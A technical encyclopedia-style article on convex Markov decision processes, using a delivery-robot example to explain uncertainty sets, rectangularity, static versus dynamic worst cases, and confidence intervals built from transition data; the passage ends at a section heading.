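# Convex Markov decision processes: carrying model uncertainty through planning and control

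## Planning when transition probabilities are only estimates

A convex Markov decision process (convex MDP) is a mathematical model for planning in a system that moves from state to state, partly by chance and partly in response to someone's decisions, when the exact probabilities are unknown. It assigns each decision a convex set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one, instead of the single distribution used in a simpler model. A plan or safety guarantee computed from the model has to hold for every distribution in the set. Operations researchers, control engineers and people who work on formal verification (proving that a system meets a mathematical specification) use such models under several names, mostly where the probabilities come from data.

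Convex MDPs extend the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. Usually each step also earns a reward or incurs a cost. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history and choose actions at random, but for many objectives a policy that assigns one action to each state does as well as any other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), explains this result. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process with random transitions and no choices.

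### A choice between two routes

Take a delivery robot that has to get from a start to a goal by either a short route or a long one. Either route can end at the goal, in a crash, or in a recovery area. From the recovery area the robot has one more attempt, which ends at the goal or in a crash. The operator has logs of earlier trips:

| From | Action | Trials | Goal | Recovery area | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
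| Start | Short route | 50 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Start | Long route | 2,000 | 1,800 | 100 | 100 |
| Recovery area | Continue | 200 | 160 | – | 40 |

Dividing each count by its number of trials gives a point estimate of each transition probability. The short route leads to the goal with probability 0.90, to the recovery area with probability 0.06 and to a crash with probability 0.04. For the long route, these probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. From the recovery area, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.80. The single MDP that uses these estimates is called the nominal model.

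To compare the routes one needs the value of each state, meaning the result that a policy achieves on average from that state onwards. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The value of a state is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The robot's operator cares only about the probability of reaching the goal, so we set the reward term to 0, the value of the goal to 1 and the value of a crash to 0.

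The standard way to solve the equation is value iteration. It starts the remaining states at 0 and applies the right-hand side again and again until the numbers settle. In the first pass the recovery area gets 0.80 and the two routes tie at 0.90, because the recovery area still counted for nothing when the pass began. The second pass separates them:

- short route: 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.948
- long route: 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.940

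A third pass changes nothing. Under the nominal model, the robot should take the short route, and its probability of reaching the goal is 94.8%.

### What the point estimates leave out

By this stage, the calculation no longer includes the trial counts. If the robot had driven the short route 5,000 times, with 4,500 arrivals, 300 recoveries and 200 crashes, the nominal model and the plan would be exactly the same.

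The short route's estimated value exceeds the long route's by 0.008, and this margin decides the plan. If just one of the three short trips that ended in the recovery area had ended in a crash, the short route's value would be 0.932 and the long route would have the higher value. The same change on the long route would move its value by 0.0004. Taking the 0.80 from the recovery area as exact, the standard error is about 0.028 for the short route's value of 0.948 and about 0.005 for the long route's 0.940. The margin is less than a third of the short route's standard error.

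The short route may be as good as it looks, or better, but the nominal model doesn't record that one estimate is based on 50 trips and the other on 2,000. The plan's predicted value also tends to be too high, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours whichever errs upwards. An action tried only a few times has the most room to err. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) starts from this kind of disappointment, noting that strategies computed from estimated parameters often perform quite differently from what their designers expected.

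Estimation errors do more damage in longer plans. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet bound the reward lost when a planner computes a policy from estimated probabilities that differ from the true ones. They do this by tracking how errors grow as the computation steps backwards in time. In the robot's two-step problem, the value of the start depends on the value of the recovery area, which is itself an estimate. A fifty-step plan would have fifty such layers of estimates.

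Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, wrote that practice at the time ignored errors in the estimated transition probabilities, and that this could seriously degrade performance. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, likewise describe optimal solutions as very sensitive to these probabilities. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) still lists neglect of this uncertainty as a common practical problem. However, sensitivity varies from problem to problem. If the short route's estimated value had been 0.99 and the long route's 0.60, fifty trips would have been plenty to choose between them, though still too few to guarantee 99%.

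### Chance within a model and doubt about the model

Two different things are uncertain for the robot. Suppose an oracle confirmed that the long route's probabilities are exactly 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and that the recovery area's are exactly 0.80 and 0.20. The robot would still crash on 6% of its long trips, and no further data would bring that figure down. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains within a known model. Whether the short route's immediate crash rate is really 4%, or 1%, or 10%, is a question about which model is true. That is epistemic uncertainty, and more trips would reduce it. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) draws the line in the same place and gives the older names "internal" and "parametric" for the two. (Iyengar's vocabulary is a trap for anyone reading across fields: he keeps "uncertainty" for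 chance with known probabilities and calls the other kind "ambiguity".)

An MDP handles the first kind of uncertainty well, but Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, argue that it fails to account robustly for the second. Averaging over the possible crash rates gives the right probability for a single trip but not for a series of trips. Suppose the short route's crash rate is either 0% or 8%, and the two are equally likely. The average, 4%, is the right number for one trip. Over ten trips, an MDP with a 4% crash rate gives a 66% chance of no immediate crash, because it treats the trips as independent. But the true rate is the same on every trip, so the chance is either 100% or about 43%. An operator who needs a guarantee has to plan for the 43%.

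A Bayesian planner would keep the two candidate rates separate, with a probability for each. Nilim and El Ghaoui object that this is hard to apply because it requires complete knowledge of a prior distribution over the transition probabilities. The convex MDP requires only the set of possible models, without weights. A barely credible model therefore counts as much as a likely one, and a badly chosen set can produce a policy that guards against a remote worst case but does poorly in realistic ones, as *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach* also warns.

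### A set in place of each distribution

Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, give the formal definition. A convex MDP has states and actions like any MDP. To each state $s$ and available action $a$ it attaches a convex set $\mathcal{F}_s^a$ of probability distributions over the next state. This is the uncertainty set. A transition then takes three steps:

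1. Someone chooses an action $a$ that is available in the current state $s$.
2. A distribution $f$ comes out of the set $\mathcal{F}_s^a$.
3. Chance draws the next state according to $f$.

An ordinary MDP has only the first and third steps. The second step represents epistemic uncertainty and keeps it separate from the chance in step 3. No probabilities govern the second step. By convention, an opponent called nature makes that choice, and we ask what result a policy can guarantee when nature always picks the distribution that is worst for the policy. That guaranteed result is the policy's robust value (the same term is used for the best guarantee that any policy can reach). Nature is a modelling device and doesn't imply that the environment is hostile. If the true distributions lie in the sets, the policy's true result can't be worse than its robust value, because nature minimised over those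 distributions too.

The definition lets nature choose the transition probabilities again on every visit to a state, even though the robot's real crash rate is fixed but unknown. This makes the bound more pessimistic in some problems and doesn't change the worst case in others.

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. If the data are consistent with both (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) as the short route's chances of goal, recovery area and crash, a convex set that includes both must also contain the halfway point (0.85, 0.08, 0.07). This requirement suits statistical uncertainty, since data that can't exclude either of two crash rates can rarely exclude the rates in between. The main benefit is that finding the worst-case distribution in the set becomes a convex optimisation problem, for which efficient algorithms exist. The simplest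 kind of convex set is defined by a lower and an upper bound on each probability.

### Where the model and its name come from

Planning with uncertain transition probabilities is a problem nearly as old as the theory of MDPs. Silver addressed it in a 1963 MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated it both as a game against a worst-case opponent and in Bayesian terms. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities*, described the possible distributions by a finite list of linear inequalities, a form that suits statistical confidence limits.

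Computer scientists arrived at the same model by a different route. In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) labelled each transition with a set of allowed probabilities, so that a specification for a probabilistic system could leave some freedom to the implementer. When the sets are intervals, the result is an interval Markov chain, which has no decisions. According to *Consistency and Refinement for Interval Markov Chains*, its standard meaning is the set of all Markov chains that respect the intervals. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) added decisions in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, putting upper and lower bounds on the transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP. They intended the bounds for missing data and also for shrinking models, since the intervals can cover the differences between similar states that are merged into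 one.

The name "robust MDP" comes from two 2005 papers that grew out of independent work, one by Iyengar and the other, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Both derived the sets of possible transition probabilities from confidence regions around the estimates, and both found that planning with such sets takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. In his technical report, Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with reaching the computational results first, but faults their early report for overlooking rectangularity, the condition that the choice of transition probabilities at one state and action does not restrict the choice at any other.

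Puggelli and colleagues introduced the name "Convex-MDP" in 2013 in work on verification, where they wanted uncertainty sets less crude than intervals. As motivation, they cite an investment study in which using intervals leads to putting all the capital into the one asset with the best guaranteed return, while using an ellipsoidal set leads to spreading it over several. They describe that one asset as having the smallest worst-case return, which must be a slip if the investor is maximising. They shorten the name to CMDP, which in most of the literature means constrained MDP.

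Reinforcement-learning papers such as *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) and *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) use "convex MDP" differently, to mean a problem with a single transition model and an objective that is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and action. This definition does not involve uncertainty about the model.

Later work goes beyond the worst case. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown transition probabilities as random variables and score a policy by a risk measure, a function that turns the policy's random return into one number. They determine which risk measures in a broad class still allow the problem to be solved with a Bellman-style recursion.

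### The case for passing a learner's uncertainty on

A formal verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and returns yes or no. The answer applies only to those models, so if a learning algorithm supplies one of them, the verifier can't detect the errors in it. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper on proving AI-based systems correct, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) therefore argue that if a learner's output comes with a measure of uncertainty, that uncertainty "must be propagated to the rest of the system" and appear in the model of the whole. They give the example of the convex MDP, which can represent uncertainty in learned transition probabilities, and add that verification and control algorithms may need to be extended to handle it.

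This argument rests on the structure of verification, without experimental evidence, and Seshia also co-wrote the 2013 paper that named the model. The logic still holds. If verification shows that the robot's nominal model meets a requirement, that result applies to a robot that crashes immediately on exactly 4% of its short trips, and fifty trips can't establish that the real robot crashes at exactly that rate.

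The older remedy in verification was to drop probabilities and let the environment do anything within broad constraints. Seshia and colleagues expect this to fail for something like a car in rush-hour traffic, because it would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful. A convex MDP can represent the nominal model, an environment that can do anything, or any level of uncertainty in between. It is the nominal model when every set contains a single distribution, and it lets the environment do anything when every set contains all distributions over the next states, in which case the short route guarantees nothing. The available data determine how large the sets should be between these extremes.

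The argument holds only if the learner reports its uncertainty accurately. If an uncertainty set is too small, planning will also underestimate the uncertainty. The sets also cover only the probabilities of outcomes that someone has listed. Seshia and colleagues point out that in heavy traffic it may be impossible to name all the variables that matter. If a robot's model lists only goal, recovery area and crash as outcomes, widening their intervals doesn't account for the possibility that the robot is stolen.

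## Representing a set of transition models

To turn the robot's logs into a convex MDP, the operator has to state, for each state and action, which distributions over the next state count as possible. These distributions form the uncertainty set. For an action with $N$ possible outcomes, let $q$ be the estimated distribution and $p$ any candidate. The entries of $p$ can't be negative and must sum to 1, and all such distributions form the probability simplex. For three outcomes, the simplex is a triangle whose corners stand for certain arrival, certain recovery and a certain crash, and an uncertainty set is a region of this triangle. The short route's estimate, (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), lies close to the arrival corner.

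The usual shapes compare as follows on the short route, with a size of $\gamma = 0.06$ and the recovery area's value held at 0.80. This size is only an illustration, since the required size depends on the number of trials and the confidence level. The constraint counts exclude the $N+1$ conditions that define the simplex.

| Shape | Condition on $p$ | Constraints | Crash probability allowed | Worst-case chance of reaching the goal |
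|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood region | $\sum_j q_j \log (q_j/p_j) \le \gamma$ | 1 | 0.4% to 14.5% | 84.3% |
| Intervals | $l_j \le p_j \le u_j$ | $2N$ | 0.4% to 14.5% | 83.7% |
| Ellipsoid | $\sum_j (p_j-q_j)^2/q_j \le 2\gamma$ | 1 | 0% to 10.8% | 87.9% |
| Relative-entropy ball | $\sum_j p_j \log (p_j/q_j) \le \gamma$ | 1 | 0% to 12.4% | 86.4% |
| $L_1$ ball | $\sum_j \lvert p_j-q_j\rvert \le \sqrt{2\gamma}$ | 1, or $2N+1$ linear ones | 0% to 21.3% | 77.5% |

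### Likelihood regions and the boxes around them

A likelihood region contains the distributions that fit the logs nearly as well as the estimate does. Puggelli and colleagues write the condition as $\sum_j q_j \log p_j \ge \beta$, where $\beta$ is below the maximum of the left side. The $\gamma$ in the table is that maximum minus $\beta$. For 50 trips and $\gamma = 0.06$, the region contains every distribution under which the observed counts are at least $e^{-50 \times 0.06}$ (about 0.05) times as probable as under the best-fitting distribution.

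The likelihood region excludes every distribution that gives probability zero to an outcome that occurred even once, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If an outcome is on the list but never occurred, its term vanishes and the region still allows it a positive probability. For example, a fourth outcome that none of the 50 trips produced could have a probability of up to 5.8%. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that when prior knowledge is expressed as a Dirichlet distribution (a standard prior over probability vectors), the result is again a likelihood region, with adjusted counts in place of the observed ones.

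Intervals need less thought. They suit cases where someone has estimated or bounded each probability separately. Plot the three probabilities of the short route along three axes, and the intervals form a box. The simplex is a slanted triangle that passes through the box, and only the slice where the two meet contains valid distributions. The smallest box around the likelihood region has these sides:

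- goal: 0.766 to 0.973
- recovery area: 0.010 to 0.177
- crash: 0.004 to 0.145

The triangle and this box intersect in a hexagon. The likelihood region is a rounded shape inside the hexagon that touches each of the six sides once, so points near the corners satisfy the intervals but lie outside the likelihood region. One corner is (0.845, 0.010, 0.145). At this corner, nearly every trip that misses the goal ends in a crash, although the logs contain more recoveries than crashes, and the observed counts are less than 1/250 as probable as under the best fit. The corner still satisfies the intervals because they limit each of the three probabilities separately.

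Intervals can also include values that no distribution in the set can take, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A rule in teaching slides for PRISM, a software tool that checks probabilistic models, removes these values. It raises each lower bound to 1 minus the sum of the other upper bounds, if that is higher, and lowers each upper bound to 1 minus the sum of the other lower bounds, if that is lower. With two outcomes, the intervals [0.1, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.8] shrink to [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8] without excluding any distribution.

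Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that interval models can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. By contrast, the PRISM slides describe both intervals and likelihood regions as statistically meaningful, with intervals the more conservative of the two. For the robot the difference is small, 83.7% against 84.3%, but it grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose an action has $N$ equally likely outcomes and half of them are successes. For small sets, the box around the likelihood region lets the success probability fall about $\sqrt{N-1}$ times as far as the region itself does, or about three times as far with ten outcomes.

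### Ellipsoids, relative entropy and total error

The ellipsoid comes from approximating the likelihood region to second order. If $p_j = q_j + d_j$ and we expand the logarithm for small $d_j$, the first-order terms cancel because the $d_j$ sum to zero, which leaves $\tfrac12 \sum_j d_j^2/q_j \le \gamma$. Puggelli and colleagues use the more general condition $\lVert R(p-q)\rVert_2 \le 1$, where the matrix $R$ sets the width of the ellipsoid in every direction.

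The ellipsoid approximates the likelihood region well when the counts are large. For the long route, with a size of 0.0015 (0.06 scaled down by the ratio of 50 trips to 2,000), the likelihood region allows immediate crash rates from 3.9% to 6.3%, and the ellipsoid allows 3.8% to 6.2%. The approximation is poor for the short route, which has only two crashes in the logs, and its errors make that route look better. The ellipsoid includes the distribution in which the robot always reaches the goal, although 5 of the 50 trips didn't. It also excludes crash rates between 10.8% and 14.5%, which the likelihood region includes.

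A relative-entropy ball uses the same measure of difference as the likelihood region, but with the two distributions swapped. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, isn't symmetric, so the swap changes which probabilities can be zero. An outcome with an estimated probability of zero must have probability zero in every model in the set, while an outcome that did occur can drop to zero. If a given accident never happened in fifty trips, it would therefore be impossible in every model, unless the operator starts from an estimate that gives it some probability.

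Iyengar approximates the relative-entropy ball of size $t$ with two simpler sets. The first is the ellipsoid $\sum_j (p_j-q_j)^2/q_j \le t$, which lies inside the ball because $\log(1+x) \le x$. He calls this approximation conservative, but a smaller set gives the planner less protection. (The ellipsoid in the table has size $2\gamma$, and this containment doesn't apply to it.) The second is an $L_1$ ball, which contains the relative-entropy ball if its radius is $\sqrt{2t}$ and the logarithms are natural. Iyengar prints $\sqrt{2\ln(2)\,t}$, which is correct for logarithms to base 2 but too small for the natural logarithms in his other formulas.

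The $L_1$ ball needs only one number besides the estimate, a limit on the total error. At most half of that limit can be moved as probability from good outcomes to bad ones. The drawback is that a shift of 17 percentage points counts the same whether the estimate is 50% or 4%, so the ball in the table allows a crash rate of 21.3%. Weighting the individual errors can correct for this, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann develop algorithms for such weighted balls.

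### Polytopes and Wasserstein balls

Any finite list of linear inequalities defines a polytope. Intervals and $L_1$ balls are special cases. A polytope can also encode knowledge that relates outcomes to each other. For example, if the operator knows that crashes are no more common than recoveries, the inequality $p_{\text{crash}} \le p_{\text{recovery}}$ removes the implausible corner of the interval set and raises the short route's worst case from 83.7% to 86.0%.

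However, someone has to supply the inequalities that define the polytope. Iyengar objects that early papers on polytope models don't discuss how to construct the polytope, and that solving the models took at least ten times as much work as ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui also object to the amount of computation that general polytopes require. Listing the corners instead doesn't solve the problem, because there can be far too many. If an action has 20 outcomes and each has a probability between 0 and 0.1, then 40 bounds describe the set, but it has 184,756 corners.

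A Wasserstein ball takes account of which outcomes resemble each other, which the shapes above do only if someone writes the resemblance in by hand. It contains every distribution $p$ that can be made from $q$ by moving probability between outcomes, provided that the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance it moves, add up to at most $\varepsilon$. If the states are cells on a floor plan, the ball allows much more probability to move one cell away from where the robot ended up in the logs than ten cells away, and the probability can move to cells that the robot never visited. Describing the ball with linear constraints takes up to $N^2$ extra variables for the moves. The choice of distance determines which distributions the ball contains, and with a poor choice it will include jumps that no real robot could make.

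### Which choices are independent

So far each set has belonged to one state and one action. A complete model also needs a rule for combining them. Suilen and colleagues explain the options with a small model that has three states. In state 0 there are two actions. Let $x$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and $y$ the probability that action $b$ does. From state 2 the process returns to state 0 with probability $z$. They give three example sets:

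$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{U}_1 &: \quad x \in [0.1, 0.9], \quad y \in [0.1, 0.9], \quad z \in [0.1, 0.9] \\
\mathcal{U}_2 &: \quad x \in [0.1, 0.4], \quad y = 2x, \quad z \in [0.1, 0.9] \\
\mathcal{U}_3 &: \quad x \in [0.1, 0.4], \quad y = 2x, \quad z = x
\end{aligned}
$$

In $\mathcal{U}_1$, nature can choose the three numbers separately. The set is a product of one set per state-action pair, $\mathcal{U} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{U}_{(s,a)}$, a property usually called $(s,a)$-rectangularity. In $\mathcal{U}_2$, choosing the distribution for action $a$ in state 0 also fixes the distribution for action $b$ in that state, but the choice in state 2 remains free. The set is therefore a product of one set per state, $\mathcal{U} = \prod_s \mathcal{U}_{(s)}$, which makes it $s$-rectangular. The set $\mathcal{U}_3$ links the choices in two states, so it is not rectangular. A wet floor that raises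 the robot's crash rate on both routes would produce a dependence like the one in $\mathcal{U}_2$. If it also raised the crash rate in the recovery area, the dependence would be like the one in $\mathcal{U}_3$.

Rectangularity restricts only the links between distributions. Within one distribution the probabilities still depend on each other, because they have to sum to 1.

Under rectangularity by state alone, it matters whether nature sees the action before choosing the transition probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which action $a$ earns 50 with probability $x$ and 100 otherwise, action $b$ earns 100 with probability $x$ and 50 otherwise, and $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it sets $x = 0.9$ for $a$ and $x = 0.1$ for $b$, so the expected reward is 55 in both cases and the actions' shared dependence on $x$ has no effect. If nature has to commit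 first, the decision-maker can toss a fair coin between $a$ and $b$ and expect 75 whatever $x$ is. Models of this kind normally assume, often implicitly, that nature commits first. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (2018) describes the resulting solutions as less conservative. They may also require a randomised policy, like the coin toss here.

Puggelli and colleagues assume rectangularity by state and action, so no set restricts another. Nature's worst choice at each state and action is therefore a separate problem, and the sets can have different shapes. They mix shapes in a model of ZeroConf, a protocol that devices on a local network use to pick their own addresses. The rate of message loss gets a likelihood region because it can be estimated from measurements. The choice of address gets an interval because a faulty device might bias it, and there are no counts from which to estimate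 that bias. The robot's operator could likewise use a likelihood region for the short route and intervals for the long one. In the recovery area the shape makes no difference, because every closed convex set of distributions over two outcomes is an interval.

Statistical methods don't always produce rectangular sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui start with a single likelihood region for all the rows of a transition matrix, so a poor fit in one row leaves less allowance for the others. To make the set rectangular, they project it onto each row, which gives every row the full allowance. The resulting set includes combinations of rows that the original region excludes, which is one drawback of rectangularity.

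### What convexity contributes

Suppose the operator has only two candidates for the short route, (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), and thinks that one of them is exactly right. With the recovery area at 0.80, they give values of 0.948 and 0.880. The convex hull of the two candidates adds every mixture of them, including the halfway point, whose value is 0.914. No mixture can do worse than 0.880, because the expected next value

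$$\sum_j p_j V_j$$

is linear in $p$. For a mixture $p = \lambda p' + (1-\lambda)p''$ it equals $\lambda$ times the value for $p'$ plus $1-\lambda$ times the value for $p''$, and an average can't be lower than the smaller of its two parts. The same holds for mixtures of any number of distributions. When the model is rectangular by state and action, one can replace each set by its hull at every step of the calculation, and the worst case stays where it was.

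The theory of robust planning therefore doesn't need convex sets. Iyengar criticised an early report by Nilim and El Ghaoui for assuming convexity, which rules out a list of candidates. Nilim and El Ghaoui's later conference paper assumes only that the sets consist of probability distributions. It treats a list of $K$ scenarios as a practical option that multiplies the computation by $K$.

Convexity makes the inner problem of finding the worst distribution tractable for all the shapes above, because a search that moves downhill in a convex set can't get stuck at a point that is merely better than its neighbours. In the complexity results that Suilen and colleagues collect, evaluating a policy under rectangularity by state and action takes polynomial time if the sets are convex. For nonconvex sets in general it is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method. Replacing a complicated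 nonconvex set with its convex hull does not by itself help, because the hull still needs a usable description.

### One fixed model or a new choice at each visit

The definition of a convex MDP assumes a dynamic nature, which may pick a new distribution from the set at every visit to a state. A static nature picks one distribution for each state and action and never changes it, which better fits the robot's fixed but unknown crash rate. The terms "static" and "dynamic" are Iyengar's; Nilim and El Ghaoui use "stationary" and "time-varying" uncertainty. The distinction makes no difference within a single delivery, because the robot never visits the same state twice.

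In an example from the PRISM slides, the better plan depends on whether nature is static or dynamic. The task is to reach a goal in exactly two steps. One action moves the process to the goal with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it is, so using it twice succeeds if the first attempt fails and the second works. A dynamic nature can set the chance of failing to 0.4 at the first step and the chance of success to 0.4 at the second, which gives a success probability of 0.16. A static nature has to use the same success probability $p$ both times, and $p(1-p)$ can't fall below 0.24. An alternative plan succeeds with probability 0.2, which is better than repeating the action if nature is dynamic but worse if it is static.

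The exact deadline causes this, because it makes the first and second attempts serve opposite purposes. Without it, the two kinds of nature often give the same worst-case value. Iyengar proves that they do for any policy that depends only on the current state, when rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon and the sets are rectangular by state and action. Against such a policy, nature solves an MDP whose actions are distributions. This MDP also has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so nature can repeat the same choice at every visit. The proof covers nonconvex sets. The two versions also agree on the probability of eventually reaching a goal. With discounting and a finite horizon the values can differ, but Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

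Where the values differ, the dynamic version gives a bound that is too cautious but still valid, since a dynamic nature can do everything a static one can. Nilim and El Ghaoui rely on this bound. They build their sets assuming that the probabilities stay fixed, which makes the statistics manageable, and then solve the dynamic problem because the static one appears to be hard. For some systems, the dynamic version is also the better description. Puggelli and colleagues consider it the right one for their ZeroConf model because the transmission channel's characteristics vary over time.

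Iyengar also remarks that the decision-maker should use a policy that learns when nature is static. This seems to contradict Suilen and colleagues, who list memoryless policies as sufficient under static uncertainty when the sets are rectangular by state and action. The two claims are compatible if Iyengar means performance on the true model. Learning can't raise the worst-case guarantee, because the true model might be the worst one in the set, and discovering that wouldn't improve the outcome. But if the true model is milder, a policy that learns can use what it finds to perform better.

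When a set links the transition probabilities of different actions in a state, learning can raise the worst-case guarantee, and replacing the set with its convex hull can then lower that guarantee for policies with memory. Suppose exactly one of two routes is permanently blocked, the operator doesn't know which, and the robot has two attempts. If the robot switches routes after a failure, it is certain to get through. The convex hull of these two models also contains a model in which each route is open with probability 50% on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts. In that model, switching routes after a failure doesn't improve the robot's chances, and no policy gets through with probability greater than 75%.

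### Possible in every model or in none

Most methods for convex MDPs assume that the same transitions are possible under every model in a set. Puggelli and colleagues assume that if a transition has probability zero under one distribution in the set, it has probability zero under all of them. Suilen and colleagues call such sets graph preserving, because every model has the same graph of possible transitions. Before calculating any probabilities, algorithms use this graph to find the states from which reaching the goal is certain or impossible.

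Without the assumption, a tiny change in a bound can change a worst-case probability from 1 to 0. In another example from the PRISM slides, a process stays where it is or moves to the goal, and the probability of moving is at least $\varepsilon$ at every step. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the process eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, nature can keep it away forever, so the worst-case probability is 0. The jump occurs because the process has unlimited time to reach the goal. Over a fixed number of steps, the worst-case probability falls smoothly to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

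Several of the sets in the table break the rule. The ellipsoid, the relative-entropy ball and the $L_1$ ball all contain both distributions in which the robot never crashes and distributions in which it often does. The likelihood region keeps every observed outcome possible, but for an outcome that never occurred it contains both zero and positive probabilities. This is harmless for the robot, because it has at most two steps to go and its value changes smoothly with the probabilities. For systems with loops, the PRISM slides raise any lower bound below a small positive number to that number. Suilen and colleagues include a positive lower bound in their definition of an interval MDP, though they note that methods from statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs, can work without one.

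Such a floor is easy to add but hard to justify from data, because no finite number of trips is enough to distinguish a probability of zero from one in a billion. If a robot keeps retrying until it gets through, a verifier that uses the floor will compute an arrival probability of one, even if the logs contain no successes.

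## Building the sets from transition data

The operator must choose a confidence level to set the sizes of the uncertainty sets. This level is the probability, over the drawing of the data, that the sets contain the true model. At a 95% level, if many operators collected logs of this size from the same robot and built their sets by the same method, at least 95% of them would get sets that contain all the true transition probabilities. The robust value is then a lower bound on a policy's real performance with the same confidence, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker note in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026). The methods below assume that every trial of an action is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which is not true if, for example, the floor gets wetter over the season.

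### One interval for each probability

The usual recipe treats each outcome as a coin toss. A trip on the short route either ends in an immediate crash or doesn't, so the crash count is like the number of heads in 50 tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent bounded quantities, the observed frequency $q_j$ from $n$ trials misses the true probability $p_j$ by $c$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nc^2}$. Setting this equal to a permitted error $\alpha$ and solving for $c$ gives the interval

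$$
q_j - c \;\le\; p_j \;\le\; q_j + c, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},
$$

cut off at 0 and 1.

The robot's model has eight unknown probabilities, three for each route and two for the recovery area, and all eight intervals have to be right at once. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, even when the errors depend on each other. This is called the union bound. The operator can therefore divide the permitted 5% evenly and give each interval $\alpha = 0.05/8 = 0.00625$. The half-width $c$ is then about 0.240 for 50 trials, 0.120 for 200 and 0.038 for 2,000. The last column of the table uses a tighter method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, with the same $\alpha$.

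| Decision | Outcome | Observed | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route (50 trials) | Goal | 0.90 | 0.660–1 | 0.731–0.980 |
| | Recovery area | 0.06 | 0–0.300 | 0.006–0.213 |
| | Crash | 0.04 | 0–0.280 | 0.002–0.182 |
| Long route (2,000 trials) | Goal | 0.90 | 0.862–0.938 | 0.880–0.918 |
| | Recovery area | 0.05 | 0.012–0.088 | 0.038–0.065 |
| | Crash | 0.05 | 0.012–0.088 | 0.038–0.065 |
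| Recovery area (200 trials) | Goal | 0.80 | 0.680–0.920 | 0.713–0.871 |
| | Crash | 0.20 | 0.080–0.320 | 0.129–0.287 |

The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times the data. The recovery area has four times as many trials as the short route, so its intervals are half as wide. Reducing the short route's half-width to 0.01 would take about 28,800 trips.

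### What dividing the error costs

The permitted error appears only inside a logarithm, so dividing it among more intervals widens each one slowly. With 50 trials, a single 95% interval for the short route would have a half-width of 0.192, compared with 0.240 when eight intervals share the error and 0.387 if 80,000 did. Going from eight intervals to 80,000 thus makes each one about 60% wider, which 2.6 times as many trials would offset. Large models need a lot of data mainly because every action in every state needs its own trials, and without any, the interval is 0 to 1.

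Dividing the error probability among fewer intervals makes each one narrower. The method Schnitzer and colleagues describe divides it by the number of all combinations of state, action and next state. For the robot, with four states and three actions, that makes 48 intervals and a half-width of 0.275 on the short route, although most of those transitions are impossible. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reduce the number of intervals by finding probabilities that don't need one. When an action has two outcomes, an interval for one determines the interval for the other, so the robot needs only seven intervals and the half-width drops to 0.237. States from which reaching the goal is certain or impossible need none. If the robot can get from any state in a group to any other with certainty, without leaving the group, only the actions that leave the group matter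 for reaching a goal.

They also replace the union bound with a product, because the trials of different actions are independent. This raises the allowed error probability for each of the robot's three distributions only from 1.667% to 1.695%. Together with better intervals, however, their changes cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of a hundred in their experiments. When several transitions are known to have the same probability, an operator can also pool their counts, which gives more trials per interval and divides the allowed error probability among fewer intervals.

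### Tighter intervals, and regions for a whole distribution

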